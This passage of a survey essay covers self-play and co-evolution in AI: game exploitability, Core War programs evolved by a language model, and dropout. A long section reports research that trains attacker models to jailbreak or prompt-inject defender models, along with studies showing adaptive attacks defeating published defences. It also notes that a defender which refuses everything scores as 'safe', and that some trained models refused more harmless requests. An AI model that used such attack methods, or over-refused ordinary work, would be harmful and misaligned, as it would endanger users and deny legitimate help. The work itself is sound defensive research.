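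Smaller games allow a stricter test because a computer can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against an agent, a quantity called exploitability. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods in five games over more than 7,000 runs. Methods based on fictitious play, and those that train replies to a growing set of policies as PSRO does, did no better than ordinary gradient methods. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then improved the learning rule without adding a population. This reduced exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with several such gradient methods, with about 5 per cent more computation. These results weaken the case that a robust agent needs a league, although the games are far smaller than Go.

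In larger games, researchers have to measure how exploitable an agent is by training an opponent against it and seeing how often the opponent wins. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for a two-player game and found that leagues and PSRO generally produced agents that were harder to exploit than one that had learned without an opponent. That is a weak baseline, and agents that improve on it can still be easy to beat. *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained Pokémon agents. The best one learned from human games and then by fictitious play, and it won some matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But when the researchers trained new opponents against the strongest agent in each of four settings, those four agents lost nearly every game. Strong human players also learned to beat the best agent after enough games.

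*When Actions Disappear* (2026) let an adversary remove some of an agent's legal moves in poker and other games. Agents trained by several kinds of self-play, including a neural version of fictitious play, did badly, and longer training did not help them recover. Unlike the adversary in Go, this one changes what the agent is allowed to do.

The variety of opponents may matter more than their number. *DiffFP* (2025) cites evidence that adding opponents helps less as a population grows. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which trained a league to play a card game, the most useful change was to keep fixed opponents with very different styles in the training mix. Guaranteeing games against these opponents, with nothing else changed, improved results against all four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. The version with guaranteed games also did better against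 those four than every other method in the study, but it finished near the bottom when the league's agents played each other. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses a similar mix for poker, combining a league with saved copies and deliberately flawed players.

Results inside a league can therefore rank agents in the wrong order for use outside it. Scores from a co-evolving contest can also mislead. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, evolved attackers and defenders for a simulated computer network. When both sides evolved, their scores fluctuated, peaked lower and stayed high for less time than when only one side evolved. The lower peaks do not show that co-evolution produced worse agents, because each side faced an improving opponent.

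## Programs that fight in Core War: Digital Red Queen

The players in Core War are short computer programs, not neural networks like the agents in StarCraft II and Go. Neural networks improve through many small changes to their weights, but changing one instruction in a Core War program can make a winning program crash at once. D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney created the game in 1984, and hobbyists have written hundreds of programs for it since. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI, uses the game to study an arms race between programs written by a language model.

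### How programs crash each other

The programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. They take turns executing one instruction at a time. A warrior starts with one process, which is a pointer to the instruction it will run next, and it can start more. Its processes share its turns, so a warrior with 100 processes runs each of them a hundredth as often, but an opponent has to stop all 100 to win.

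A process dies when it reaches a DAT, an instruction that only stores data. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can kill an opponent's processes by writing a DAT into the opponent's code. Warriors can also rewrite their own code as they run.

Bombers write DATs at regular intervals throughout memory without looking for a target. Replicators copy themselves so often that some copies usually survive, and scanners search for enemy code before they attack. Players call these strategies stone, paper and scissors, because replicators tend to beat bombers, scanners tend to beat replicators, and bombers tend to beat scanners. One would therefore expect two-sided selection in Core War to cycle.

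### One new champion per round

Digital Red Queen, or DRQ, begins with a single warrior. In the first round, a language model rewrites programs to find one that does well against that warrior. The best program of each round, called its champion, joins the opponents and stays fixed. The second round therefore looks for a program that does well against both the original warrior and the first champion, and each later round adds another opponent.

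The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a manual for the game's programming language, one program, and an instruction to improve that program. The prompt doesn't include the program's battle results, and the model's weights don't change, so those results affect later programs only through selection.

The new program fights all its opponents at once. In a battle with $N$ warriors and $T$ time steps, the fitness of warrior $i$ is:

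$$F_i=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_\tau^i}{\sum_j A_\tau^j}$$

Here $A_\tau^i$ is 1 if warrior $i$ is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it isn't, so the survivors divide each step's points equally. If one of two warriors crashes a quarter of the way through a battle, it gets $2\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=0.25$ points and the winner gets the other 1.75. If both survive to the end, they tie with 1 point each. Kumar and colleagues averaged every result over 20 battles of up to 80,000 steps, with random starting positions.

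In larger battles, when a warrior dies, the formula benefits all the survivors equally, regardless of which one killed it. For example, if B crashes C halfway through a three-warrior battle and A merely survives, A and B each get 1.25 and C gets 0.5. A round's champion may therefore owe its score partly to fights between its opponents and may not be able to beat each of them alone. Kumar and colleagues used one-on-one battles to measure how good the champions were, which avoids this problem.

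### A grid of behaviours

Within each round, DRQ searches with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidate found for each type of behaviour. The designer chooses what counts as behaviour. DRQ uses two axes, the number of processes a warrior starts and the number of memory addresses it uses during battle. Both axes have logarithmic scales, so the step from 10 to 100 processes is as large as the step from 100 to 1,000. Together they form a grid, and each cell has room for one program. After filling some cells with starting programs, the search repeats four steps:

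1. It picks a program at random from the grid.
2. The language model modifies the program.
3. The new program fights the round's opponents, which determines its fitness and its cell.
4. The new program takes the cell if the cell is empty or its current occupant has a lower fitness. Otherwise, the search discards the new program.

Suppose the best program so far has one process and a fitness of 1.6, and the model then writes one that starts 500 processes but scores only 0.7. A search that kept only the highest-scoring program would discard the new one. MAP-Elites puts it in an empty cell, where later changes may correct its faults. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, compare this to judging an ant's speed against other ants, since there would be no ants if they had to outrun cheetahs.

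Unlike the spatial grids of Hillis and Lipizzaner, this grid places each program according to what it does, so a changed program can land in any cell, and programs in neighbouring cells never compete. Both kinds of grid stop one successful type from taking over.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the grid helped by replacing it with a single cell, so that every program competed for one place. Fitness within each round was significantly lower, especially in later rounds. This supports using MAP-Elites for the search, but the comparison used each round's own opponents, so it does not show whether the grid also produces champions that do better against outside opponents.

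The grids also show roughly which behaviours succeed. On average, warriors with many processes had the highest fitness. Among warriors with few processes, those that used a lot of memory did best. Kumar and colleagues caution that these averages combine scores earned against different opponents.

### Specialists and generalists

As a baseline without an arms race, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors against fixed targets. They ran a single round of 1,000 search steps against each of 294 human-written warriors.

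| Programs | Human-written warriors beaten | Beaten or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One program written without evolution, on average | 1.7% | – |
| Best-of-eight sampling, programs counted together | 22.1% | – |
| Evolved specialists, counted together | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist, on average | – | 27.9% |

The 89.1 per cent figure includes every human-written warrior that at least one specialist beat, and the 96.3 per cent figure also includes those that at least one specialist tied. A large group can easily score well on this measure. If ten programs each beat or tied a random 27.9 per cent of the warriors, together they would cover about 96 per cent. The average for a single specialist is a better guide to what the search produced, because each program fitted its own target and usually lost to other warriors.

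The comparison with sampling is also biased towards evolution, because the 294 runs of 1,000 steps used far more language model calls than best-of-eight sampling did. A fair test would give both methods the same number of calls.

### What changed over the rounds

In the main experiment, Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human-written warriors and continued them for many rounds. They varied how many recent champions each new program had to face, from the latest one to the last ten. They then measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied in one-on-one battles, but did not use these results for selection.

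Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, even in runs that kept only the latest champion. One evolved program beat 80 per cent of the human-written warriors and beat or tied 85 per cent.

Changing opponents may not explain the whole rise. Every round began with all the earlier champions in the grid, so later champions also came from much more search. A run of the same total length against one fixed opponent would show how much of the rise came from the extra search, but Kumar and colleagues don't report one.

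The history had a clearer effect on cycling, which historical opponents are expected to reduce. Kumar and colleagues counted 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors triples among the champions when programs evolved against the last ten champions than when they evolved against only the latest one.

As the rounds went on, champions from different runs became more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues described by each champion's fitness against each of the human-written warriors. The champions' code did not become more alike, as measured by a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate model calculates from the source code. Sakana AI's own summary, *Digital Red Queen*, compares this to convergent evolution, such as the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats.

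### How far the biology goes

The convergence is weak. It appears only when many runs are averaged, and some runs don't show it. The fitted curve is logarithmic, so each drop of the same size takes twice as many rounds as the one before.

Improvement alone would also produce some convergence. Two programs that each beat half of the human-written warriors could beat entirely different ones, but two that each beat 90 per cent must have at least 80 per cent in common, even if one is a bomber and the other a replicator. Similar results therefore don't show that the programs fight in similar ways. The wings of birds and bats, by contrast, are similar in shape as well as in use.

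Within a single run, champions also changed less from one round to the next. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this from DRQ's design. The newest champion is half of the opposition in round 2 but a tenth in round 10, so the objective changes less and less. When the history is limited to ten champions, the newest one's share stays at a tenth from then on. Starting each round from the earlier champions probably slows the change further. Neither feature directly explains why separate runs became more alike.

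The shared language model's habits could pull separate runs towards the same few designs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models modify small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87 per cent of these chains, more than 93 per cent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Ordinary random mutation had no comparable effect.

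However, Gurkan and colleagues measured the structure of code, and DRQ found no convergence in code. The two measures differ, since a text embedding can also reflect wording and layout. But the embedding did contain some information about what the programs did, because a linear formula could use it to predict 44 per cent of the variation in generality. The language model may therefore explain the convergence, but this hasn't been established. Repeating the runs with several models, or with random mutation, would help to settle the question.

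The name "Red Queen" fits DRQ only loosely. In Van Valen's hypothesis, every species keeps adapting to the others, but in DRQ only the newest program adapts while its opponents stay fixed. This is closer to fictitious play, or to AlphaStar's practice against saved players, than to the mutual co-evolution of hosts and parasites. Sakana AI describes the method as a minimal version of earlier self-play methods and leaves simultaneous co-evolution to future work.

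In *Import AI 440*, Clark concludes from the experiment that competition between millions of AI agents in cybersecurity and the economy will drive their evolution in a similar way. The experiment offers limited support for this. The warriors contain no AI, although Clark writes that each one calls the language model. The model only wrote them, and it did not get better at the game over the rounds.

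### When both sides keep adapting

Dharna and colleagues had already studied a contest between programs in which both sides keep changing. In their game Car Tag, a fast pursuer that can't turn sharply chases a slower evader that can. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side, alternating between them. One version of the method kept a single program per side and tried to improve it. Another kept every new kind of program, however badly it played. A third combined these aims using a form of MAP-Elites without fixed axes. A program joined the collection if the language model judged it to be novel. Otherwise, it had to outscore the most similar program already there.

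A control version gave the model its previous program but no results from the game. Only the combined version produced strong programs for both sides, but the differences between the best programs were not statistically significant. The control's best pursuer also did better than two designed by people. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned good methods of pursuit from its training data, in which case the contest could add little. The control did much worse in their second game, where one program tries to get a password out of a guarded language model. Feedback from the contest therefore seems to matter more when the model hasn't already learned a good solution.

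Two studies from 2026 let a program's tests evolve too. *COvolve* (2026) sets policies written by language models against environments that language models also write. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved coding agents alongside the reviewers that grade their work. They kept the reviewer fixed for a period so that all the agents faced the same standard. A new reviewer could replace it only by doing better on examples with known answers, and the system then deleted every score that depended on the old reviewer. Deleting them prevents an agent from surviving on an outdated score, which is the usual danger of elitism under co-evolution.

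On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the best agent solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for an agent from a search with fixed evaluation. The reviewer's grades supplemented the benchmark's own tests, so part of the gain may come simply from having extra grades. The reviewers also differ from parasites because they are selected mainly for accuracy.

### Mixed models and better scoring

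*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026), the most direct follow-up to DRQ, reused its code to link four searches that sent their champions to one another, both as opponents and as starting material for empty cells. Together, the four searches made as many language model calls as a single search. With four different models, their combined grids filled 80.6 per cent of the cells, compared with 59.0 per cent for four searches with the same model and 63.0 per cent for a single search. The increase in variety therefore came from mixing the models rather than from dividing the work.

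The evidence on generality is weaker. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, peak generality averaged 85 per cent in the mixed group, 82.5 per cent in the group with one model and 77.5 per cent alone. The mixed group came first for all four models, but scores often varied as much between runs within a group as between groups. The study also doesn't show whether the benefit comes from facing the shared champions as unfamiliar opponents or from borrowing their code.

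Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, did remove such components one at a time. They evolved programs of 500 to 1,700 lines for a game of capture the flag between teams of three boats, and added each new champion to the set of opponents. With one language model, their programs won 62 per cent of games against held-out opponents. Programs from a rival system with fixed opponents won 34 per cent, although they did slightly better against the opponents they had trained on. Both systems ran the same number of search steps, but the one with evolving opponents used more computation.

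Its other advantage was more careful scoring. The search ranked candidates by three games against each opponent, and these scores had almost no correlation with results over 20 to 40 games. Promising candidates therefore played 20 games per opponent before the system accepted them as champions. The table shows what happened when Li and colleagues removed each part, using a combined score for wins and winning margins:

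| Version | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.521 |
| Without champions as opponents | 0.450 |
| Without extra weight on the hardest opponent | 0.424 |
| Without the 20-game check | 0.385 |
| Without any of the three | 0.432 |

Removing the 20-game check hurt performance the most, and removing the evolved opponents hurt it the least. Each version ran only once, and the version with none of the three parts beat two of the versions that lacked only one, so the exact order may be due to chance. Still, evolving opponents can't help much if the scores are too noisy to identify which candidates beat them.

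## Attackers and defenders trained together for safer language models

Developers now run contests similar to Core War to make language models harder to misuse. One model, the attacker, earns a reward when its text makes a second model, the defender, misbehave. The defender earns a reward for resisting. The misuse takes two main forms. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. Prompt injection matters more now that models work as agents, which can send messages, spend money and delete files.

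### What carries over from hosts and pathogens

A typical round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a goal and writes an attack.
2. The defender attempts an ordinary task, or answers a request, with the attack in place.
3. Automatic judges check whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender did its job.
4. Training makes the rewarded behaviour of each model more likely, either for both at once or for each in turn.

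Constant pressure from new attacks and a memory of old ones both carry over from biology. Developers provide the memory by saving past attackers and continuing to use them as opponents. Dong and colleagues describe artificial immune systems, an older family of algorithms that also copies immune memory.

But no designer decides what a pathogen gains from infecting a host. Here the designer writes both rewards, and a careless choice can ruin the defender, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe. CoER, a system from September 2026, gives the defender 1 point for finishing its task safely, −0.2 for resisting the attack without finishing, and −1 if the attack succeeds. If $S$ is the share of tasks finished safely and $A$ the share of attacks that succeed, the average reward is:

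$$S-0.2\,(1-S-A)-A=1.2\,S-0.8\,A-0.2$$

Giving up on a task to avoid an attack therefore gains 0.8 points, and finishing the task safely gains another 1.2.

Real attackers also arrive only after the defender has stopped learning. They can study it for as long as they like and may differ from the attacker it trained against.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request that may be harmful or harmless. It wins if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request.

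They proved that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero and an unsafe reply scores less. Since the defender could always refuse, its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt led to a reply that scored below zero, the attacker would gain by sending only that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge. Training may also cycle around an equilibrium without reaching it.

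The table shows results for a model with 14 billion parameters. Attack success is the share of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and chat quality is the model's win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary requests.

| Training | Attack success | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 21.0% |
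| Defender only, plus ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Self-play protected the model much better than training against fixed attacks did, but on its own it made the model worse at conversation. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training restored the quality but lost about a fifth of the safety gain. Some models also refused more requests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 98.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious before self-play and 93.6 per cent afterwards.

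The defender trained against fixed attacks learned those particular attacks and soon resisted nearly all of them, which made it look better during training than the defender in self-play. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender also narrowed, using one tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 per cent in self-play.

Liu and colleagues also ran three automated tools that adapt their attacks to the finished model. For the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play reduced the success rate of the strongest tool, which attacks over several messages, from 76 to 66 per cent, so most of its attacks still worked. The other two tools' success rates fell from 22 to 11 per cent and from 17 to 10.5 per cent.

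### Freezing one side

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, measured what each side contributes by stopping the other from changing. Their defender is an agent with 7 billion parameters that learns from rewards. The attacker's own weights never change. A fixed language model proposes prompt injections, and a search keeps a tree of what it has tried. At each step the search follows the branch $v$ with the highest value of:

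$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of attempts on that branch, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ the number of successes, and $N_u$ the number of attempts on its parent branch. $\tilde\Lambda_v$ measures how long the defender took, on average, to depart visibly from its task. The first term favours attacks that work and are hard to notice. The second, weighted by a constant $C$, favours branches the search has explored little. Once the defender learns to resist attacks from a branch, that branch's success rate drops and the search moves to other branches.

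| What changes | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

Attack success fell fastest when the defender faced a frozen attacker, but this was an easier test because the defender trained on the same attacks used to measure its progress. Once it resisted nearly all of them, it learned little from the remaining rounds. When both sides changed, the search replaced each attack that stopped working, so the slower fall reflects resistance to a wider range of attacks.

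Results on tasks that neither defender had trained on support this explanation. The defender whose failure rate had reached zero against its fixed attacks fell for 9.7 per cent of the test attacks, while the co-trained defender fell for 4.2 per cent. The co-trained defender also completed more of its users' tasks under attack, 83.1 per cent compared with 76.2 per cent.

Most of the improvement nevertheless came from training the model to imitate examples of good behaviour, which reduced the share of test attacks that succeeded from 36.4 to 14.4 per cent. Changing the attacks during training accounts for only the last 5.5 points of a 32-point fall, although it more than halved the remaining success rate.

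Like the frozen defender, a released model stays fixed while attackers improve. But over a quarter of attacks already succeeded against the frozen defender when that run began, so the run doesn't show how the finished defender would fare. Tests with two sets of attacks that adapt to the model under test give a better idea. These attacks succeeded 8.1 and 12.4 per cent of the time against the finished defender, compared with 18.9 and 17.5 per cent against Meta-SecAlign, the best rival defence.

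But on these attacks, Yang and colleagues compared CoDeL only with other defences, not with the version trained on fixed attacks. The results therefore show that the whole system generalises better than the other defences, but not that co-evolution is the reason. CoDeL also did best on a third set of attacks, but its own search had produced them.

CoDeL did not make the agent less useful overall. Without any attack, the agent finished 77.9 per cent of its tasks, up from 63.2 per cent before training. All these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

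### Current and past opponents

Attack success can also rise during co-training while the defender improves, if the attacker improves more. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model, one as the defending agent and the other as an attacker that could try several times within a task and adjust to what the agent did. The attacker's success rate rose from 29 per cent in the first quarter of training to 40 per cent in the last. But when both the trained defender and the original model were tested against the same frozen attacker, 25.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against the trained defender, compared with 41.3 per cent against the original model.

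In 40 per cent of the training games that involved an attack, the current attacker met the current defender. Another 25 per cent used a saved attacker, 25 per cent a saved defender, and 10 per cent fixed attacks. Saved versions that earned higher rewards were more likely to stay in the pool, which is the closest CoER comes to natural selection. To test the value of past opponents, Zhang and colleagues trained versions without some or all of them:

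| Past opponents in training | Attack success against the trained defender | Trained attacker's success against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Past attackers only | 28.0% | 58.2% |
| Past defenders only | 27.5% | 63.1% |
| Both | 26.4% | 65.7% |

Past opponents helped the attacker more than the defender. For the defender, the first and last rows differ by 25 attacks out of 1,187, and each version had only one training run, so chance could explain the difference. Saving only past attackers, as an earlier system called ARLAS does, made almost no difference here.

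In the training records, current attackers did 1.8 points worse than saved ones against the current defender in the first third of training and 7.6 points better in the last third. Zhang and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from these training curves, because the tasks and the opponents kept changing. The shift could have happened because the current attacker improved or because the pool of saved attackers changed.

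### Learning from demonstrations

After co-training, CoER's defender went through a further stage that helped far more. Two stronger models carried out tasks while the saved attackers tried to mislead them, and the defender learned to imitate the runs in which they stayed safe and finished the job. Attack success fell from 25.8 to 0.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of this stage and of co-training in a controlled experiment with four versions, all of which learned from the same number of demonstrations. The table shows attack success:

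| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained | 9.0% | 0.3% |

Demonstrations under fixed attacks, without co-training, did better than co-training alone. But co-training still helped by giving the defender a better start and supplying attackers that drew out more useful demonstrations.

The test attacker came from the same training run as the attackers behind those demonstrations, which probably makes the results in the right-hand column look better than they should. When GPT-5.4 served as an outside attacker and pursued kinds of goal that CoER had not trained on, its success rate was 37.4 per cent against the original model, 15.8 per cent after co-training and 14.1 per cent after the demonstrations. The demonstration stage therefore removed nearly all of the familiar attacker's remaining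 successes but only about a tenth of GPT-5.4's.

Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished defender and kept training one of their attackers against it, and the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6 per cent. That is encouraging, but the attacker started at 0.4 per cent, so the two sides were close to disengaged and it had little to learn from. Repeated attempts worked better than further training, with at least one attempt succeeding on 5 per cent of tasks when four saved attackers each tried every task twice.

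Across all tasks without attacks, CoER's defender completed 80.5 per cent, slightly more than the original model's 77.9 per cent. The change varied widely by type of task. In one evaluation, the defender completed 11 of 16 banking tasks, down from 15, and 12 of 20 shopping tasks, up from 7.

Attacks can also fail because a model does very little. Lifelong Defender, an earlier co-trained model for conversations, had an attack success rate of only 2.4 per cent under adaptive attacks in one version, but it completed only 7.6 per cent of tasks without an attack. It has a different base model and was never trained for these tasks, so co-training may not be the reason it completed so few.

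### Many defenders at once

OpenAI has used this kind of training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. GPT-Red can try out attacks on a defender before submitting one. It gets no reward for an attack that changes something a real outsider could not reach. This rule also keeps it from overpowering the defender by cheating.

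In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different strengths forced it to look for each one's weaknesses. Many of the attacks that had worked for an early version of the attacker failed when the researchers tried them on other defenders.

A smaller experiment compared defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning with defenders trained against frozen attackers. Those facing the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This does not contradict CoDeL's result, because Wallace and colleagues measured robustness on held-out tests, not on the training attacks. Later versions of the attacker did better against almost every saved defender, so there was little sign of cycling.

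OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In new scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against the finished model in fewer than 4 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection from a 2025 competition, but people had written those attacks against older models. On harder tests, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and types of task left out of the robustness training, it resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". They also set out to measure unnecessary refusals, but their main charts cover only resistance to attacks.

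### Attackers who arrive afterwards

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading it can be to test a defence with old attacks. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero. Most of the defences then failed more than 90 per cent of the time. One of the automated attackers was a genetic algorithm in which a language model made the mutations.

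Several of the defences had been trained on fixed collections of attacks. Meta-SecAlign had reported 2 per cent attack success on a standard benchmark, and the evolutionary attacker raised it to 96 per cent. The new attacks also got past Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a minimax objective. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

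In the same study, people did better than the automated attackers. On a selected set of cases, more than 500 participants collectively broke every defence, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. Automated attackers have since improved. In scenarios from the 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human participants had, although people may still find kinds of attack that it would miss.

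The 2025 results don't refute the four co-trained systems, because none of them was among the 12 defences, but they do show which test matters most. The table gives attack success for each system by type of test. Because the tasks differ, the figures can be compared only roughly, and only within a row.

| System | Attacker from its own training | Held-out attacks | Other attackers that adapt to the finished model |
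|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 14 billion parameters | – | 0–37% | 10.5%, 11% and 66% |
| CoDeL | 3% | 4% | 8% and 12% |
| CoER | 0.2% | 0–2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 | Under 4% | 0% (human), 11% to almost 50% (hardest tests) | – |

The rates for CoDeL and CoER are highest in the last column. This resembles Go, where KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it trained against but still lost to new ones, though the remaining weakness here is much smaller.

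CoDeL may be more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than these tests suggest, because the attackers in them may have been weak. Meta-SecAlign let through 96 per cent of attacks in the 2025 study but only 18.9 per cent in the first of CoDeL's two adaptive tests. Yang and colleagues had retrained Meta-SecAlign on a smaller model with their own data, but a gap that wide still suggests that their test attackers were much less persistent than the ones in 2025. How CoDeL would do against the stronger attackers is unknown.

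## Recombination: dropout and the merging of trained networks

CoER and CoDeL train and reuse whole models, but neither builds a new model from parts of two others. Most plants and animals reproduce in a similar way, by mixing genes from two parents, even though this breaks up combinations that already work well. One theory of why they do so helped motivate dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Other researchers have applied recombination more directly, by crossing trained networks with each other.

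### Genes that mix well

Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) argued that breaking up good combinations is part of what sex does for a species. Their simulations showed that sexual populations favour mixability, a gene variant's ability to work well with many different partners. Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) illustrates this with two genes, A and B, that have three variants each. The table gives the fitness of every combination:

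| | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| $B_2$ | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| $B_3$ | 4 | 4 | 6 |

In an asexual population, $A_1B_1$ and $A_2B_2$ take over because offspring inherit the whole pair. In a sexual population, each variant is repeatedly paired with new partners, so its average fitness across them matters. If all the variants are equally common, $A_1$ and $A_2$ average 4 and $A_3$ averages about 4.7. $A_3$ therefore spreads, as does $B_3$, and their advantage grows as they are paired with each other more often. The population ends up with a fitness of 6 instead of 7, but its variants never score below 4 with any partner.

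The outcome depends on the variants' starting shares. If $A_1$ and $B_1$ each start with 80 per cent and the other variants with 10 per cent each, $A_1$ averages 6.1 and $A_3$ only 4.2, so the specialists win even with sex.

A real population can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, tested whether that is enough to identify the better mixer. They defined a variant's mixability as its average fitness over all possible combinations. With $L$ genes and $n$ variants of each, variant $i$ of the first gene has a mixability of:

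$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{n^{L-1}}\sum_{i_2,\ldots,i_L} w_{i,i_2,\ldots,i_L}$$

Here $w$ is the fitness of one complete combination. In one simulation, 2,000 parents with 16 genes each produced about 3 per cent of the 65,536 possible combinations. When one variant was at least 8 per cent more mixable than its rival, selection favoured it in 98 per cent or more of the trials. When the advantage was about 1 per cent, selection favoured it in only 59 per cent. These figures come from a version of the simulation that removed chance differences in how many offspring each parent had.

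The theory grew out of a puzzle in computing. *Sex as an Algorithm* (Livnat and Papadimitriou, 2016) reports a general impression that genetic algorithms, which recombine solutions, do worse in practice than local search, which only makes small changes to them. In nature, by contrast, species that never exchange genes are rare. Papadimitriou's explanation to the Simons Foundation was that sex is second-rate at solving a fixed problem but does better when the problem keeps changing. Livnat added that the theory doesn't explain how sex survives in the short term despite its disadvantages. Hamilton had proposed parasites as the explanation for that.

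### How dropout works

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) cites the mixability theory as a motivation. A gene in a sexual species can't depend on a large set of partners, because the next generation will break up the set. Dropout is meant to make the units of a neural network similarly independent, so that each computes something useful without relying on others to correct its mistakes.

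They also compare the idea to conspiracies. One plot that needs fifty people is more fragile than ten plots that need five each. If each person plays their part correctly 90 per cent of the time, the large plot succeeds about once in 200 attempts, while at least one of the ten small plots almost always succeeds.

For every training example, dropout keeps each unit with probability $p$ and temporarily removes the rest. For hidden units, which sit between the input and output, one half is often close to the best value of $p$. After training, all the units stay in place, and the program multiplies their outgoing weights by $p$ so that the next layer receives the same total input on average as it did in training.

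As an example, suppose two hidden units both output 1. The network's answer is the sum of their weights, and the correct answer is 12. Without dropout, any two weights that add up to 12 are perfect, including 30 and −18, where the second unit merely corrects the first. With $p=\tfrac12$, four cases are equally likely:

| Weights | Both kept | First only | Second only | Neither | Mean squared error |
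|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and −18 | 12 | 30 | −18 | 0 | 342 |
| 6 and 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 48 |

The error is lowest when both weights are 8, so dropout has spread the output evenly across the two units. After training, the program halves both weights and the network outputs 8, a third below the target of 12. The shortfall shrinks as the number of units grows, and with 100 units the output would be 11.88.

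### Rival explanations

The same example supports two explanations that don't involve genes. One is that dropout averages many networks. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ smaller ones, over a million if $n$ is 20, and dropout trains a random selection of them with shared weights. In the last row of the table, the four smaller networks' answers average 8, the same answer the full network gives with halved weights. In networks with several layers, halving the weights only approximates an average.

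The other explanation is that dropout is a form of regularisation, which means discouraging a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. The mean squared error in the example equals:

$$\big(12-p(w_1+w_2)\big)^2+p(1-p)\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

The first term is the error of the network after training. The second is a penalty on large weights, much like weight decay, a standard method that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Here one could therefore get the same weights without dropout by adding the penalty directly. Srivastava and colleagues point out that replacing dropout with a penalty in this way works in simple cases.

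The genetic explanation is compatible with the other two, because all three describe the same procedure, but it adds the least. Dropout works on a single network, with no parents, offspring or selection, and takes only the random change of partners from biology.

Early results showed that dropout worked, but not why. On the MNIST digits, the best comparable standard network misclassified 1.60 per cent of test images, while the first dropout network in the paper misclassified 1.35 per cent. The dropout network also had an extra layer and more units per layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. With further changes, the error fell to 0.95 per cent in a network with over 65 million parameters. A network that large would normally overfit badly on 60,000 training images.

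### Dropout in large models today

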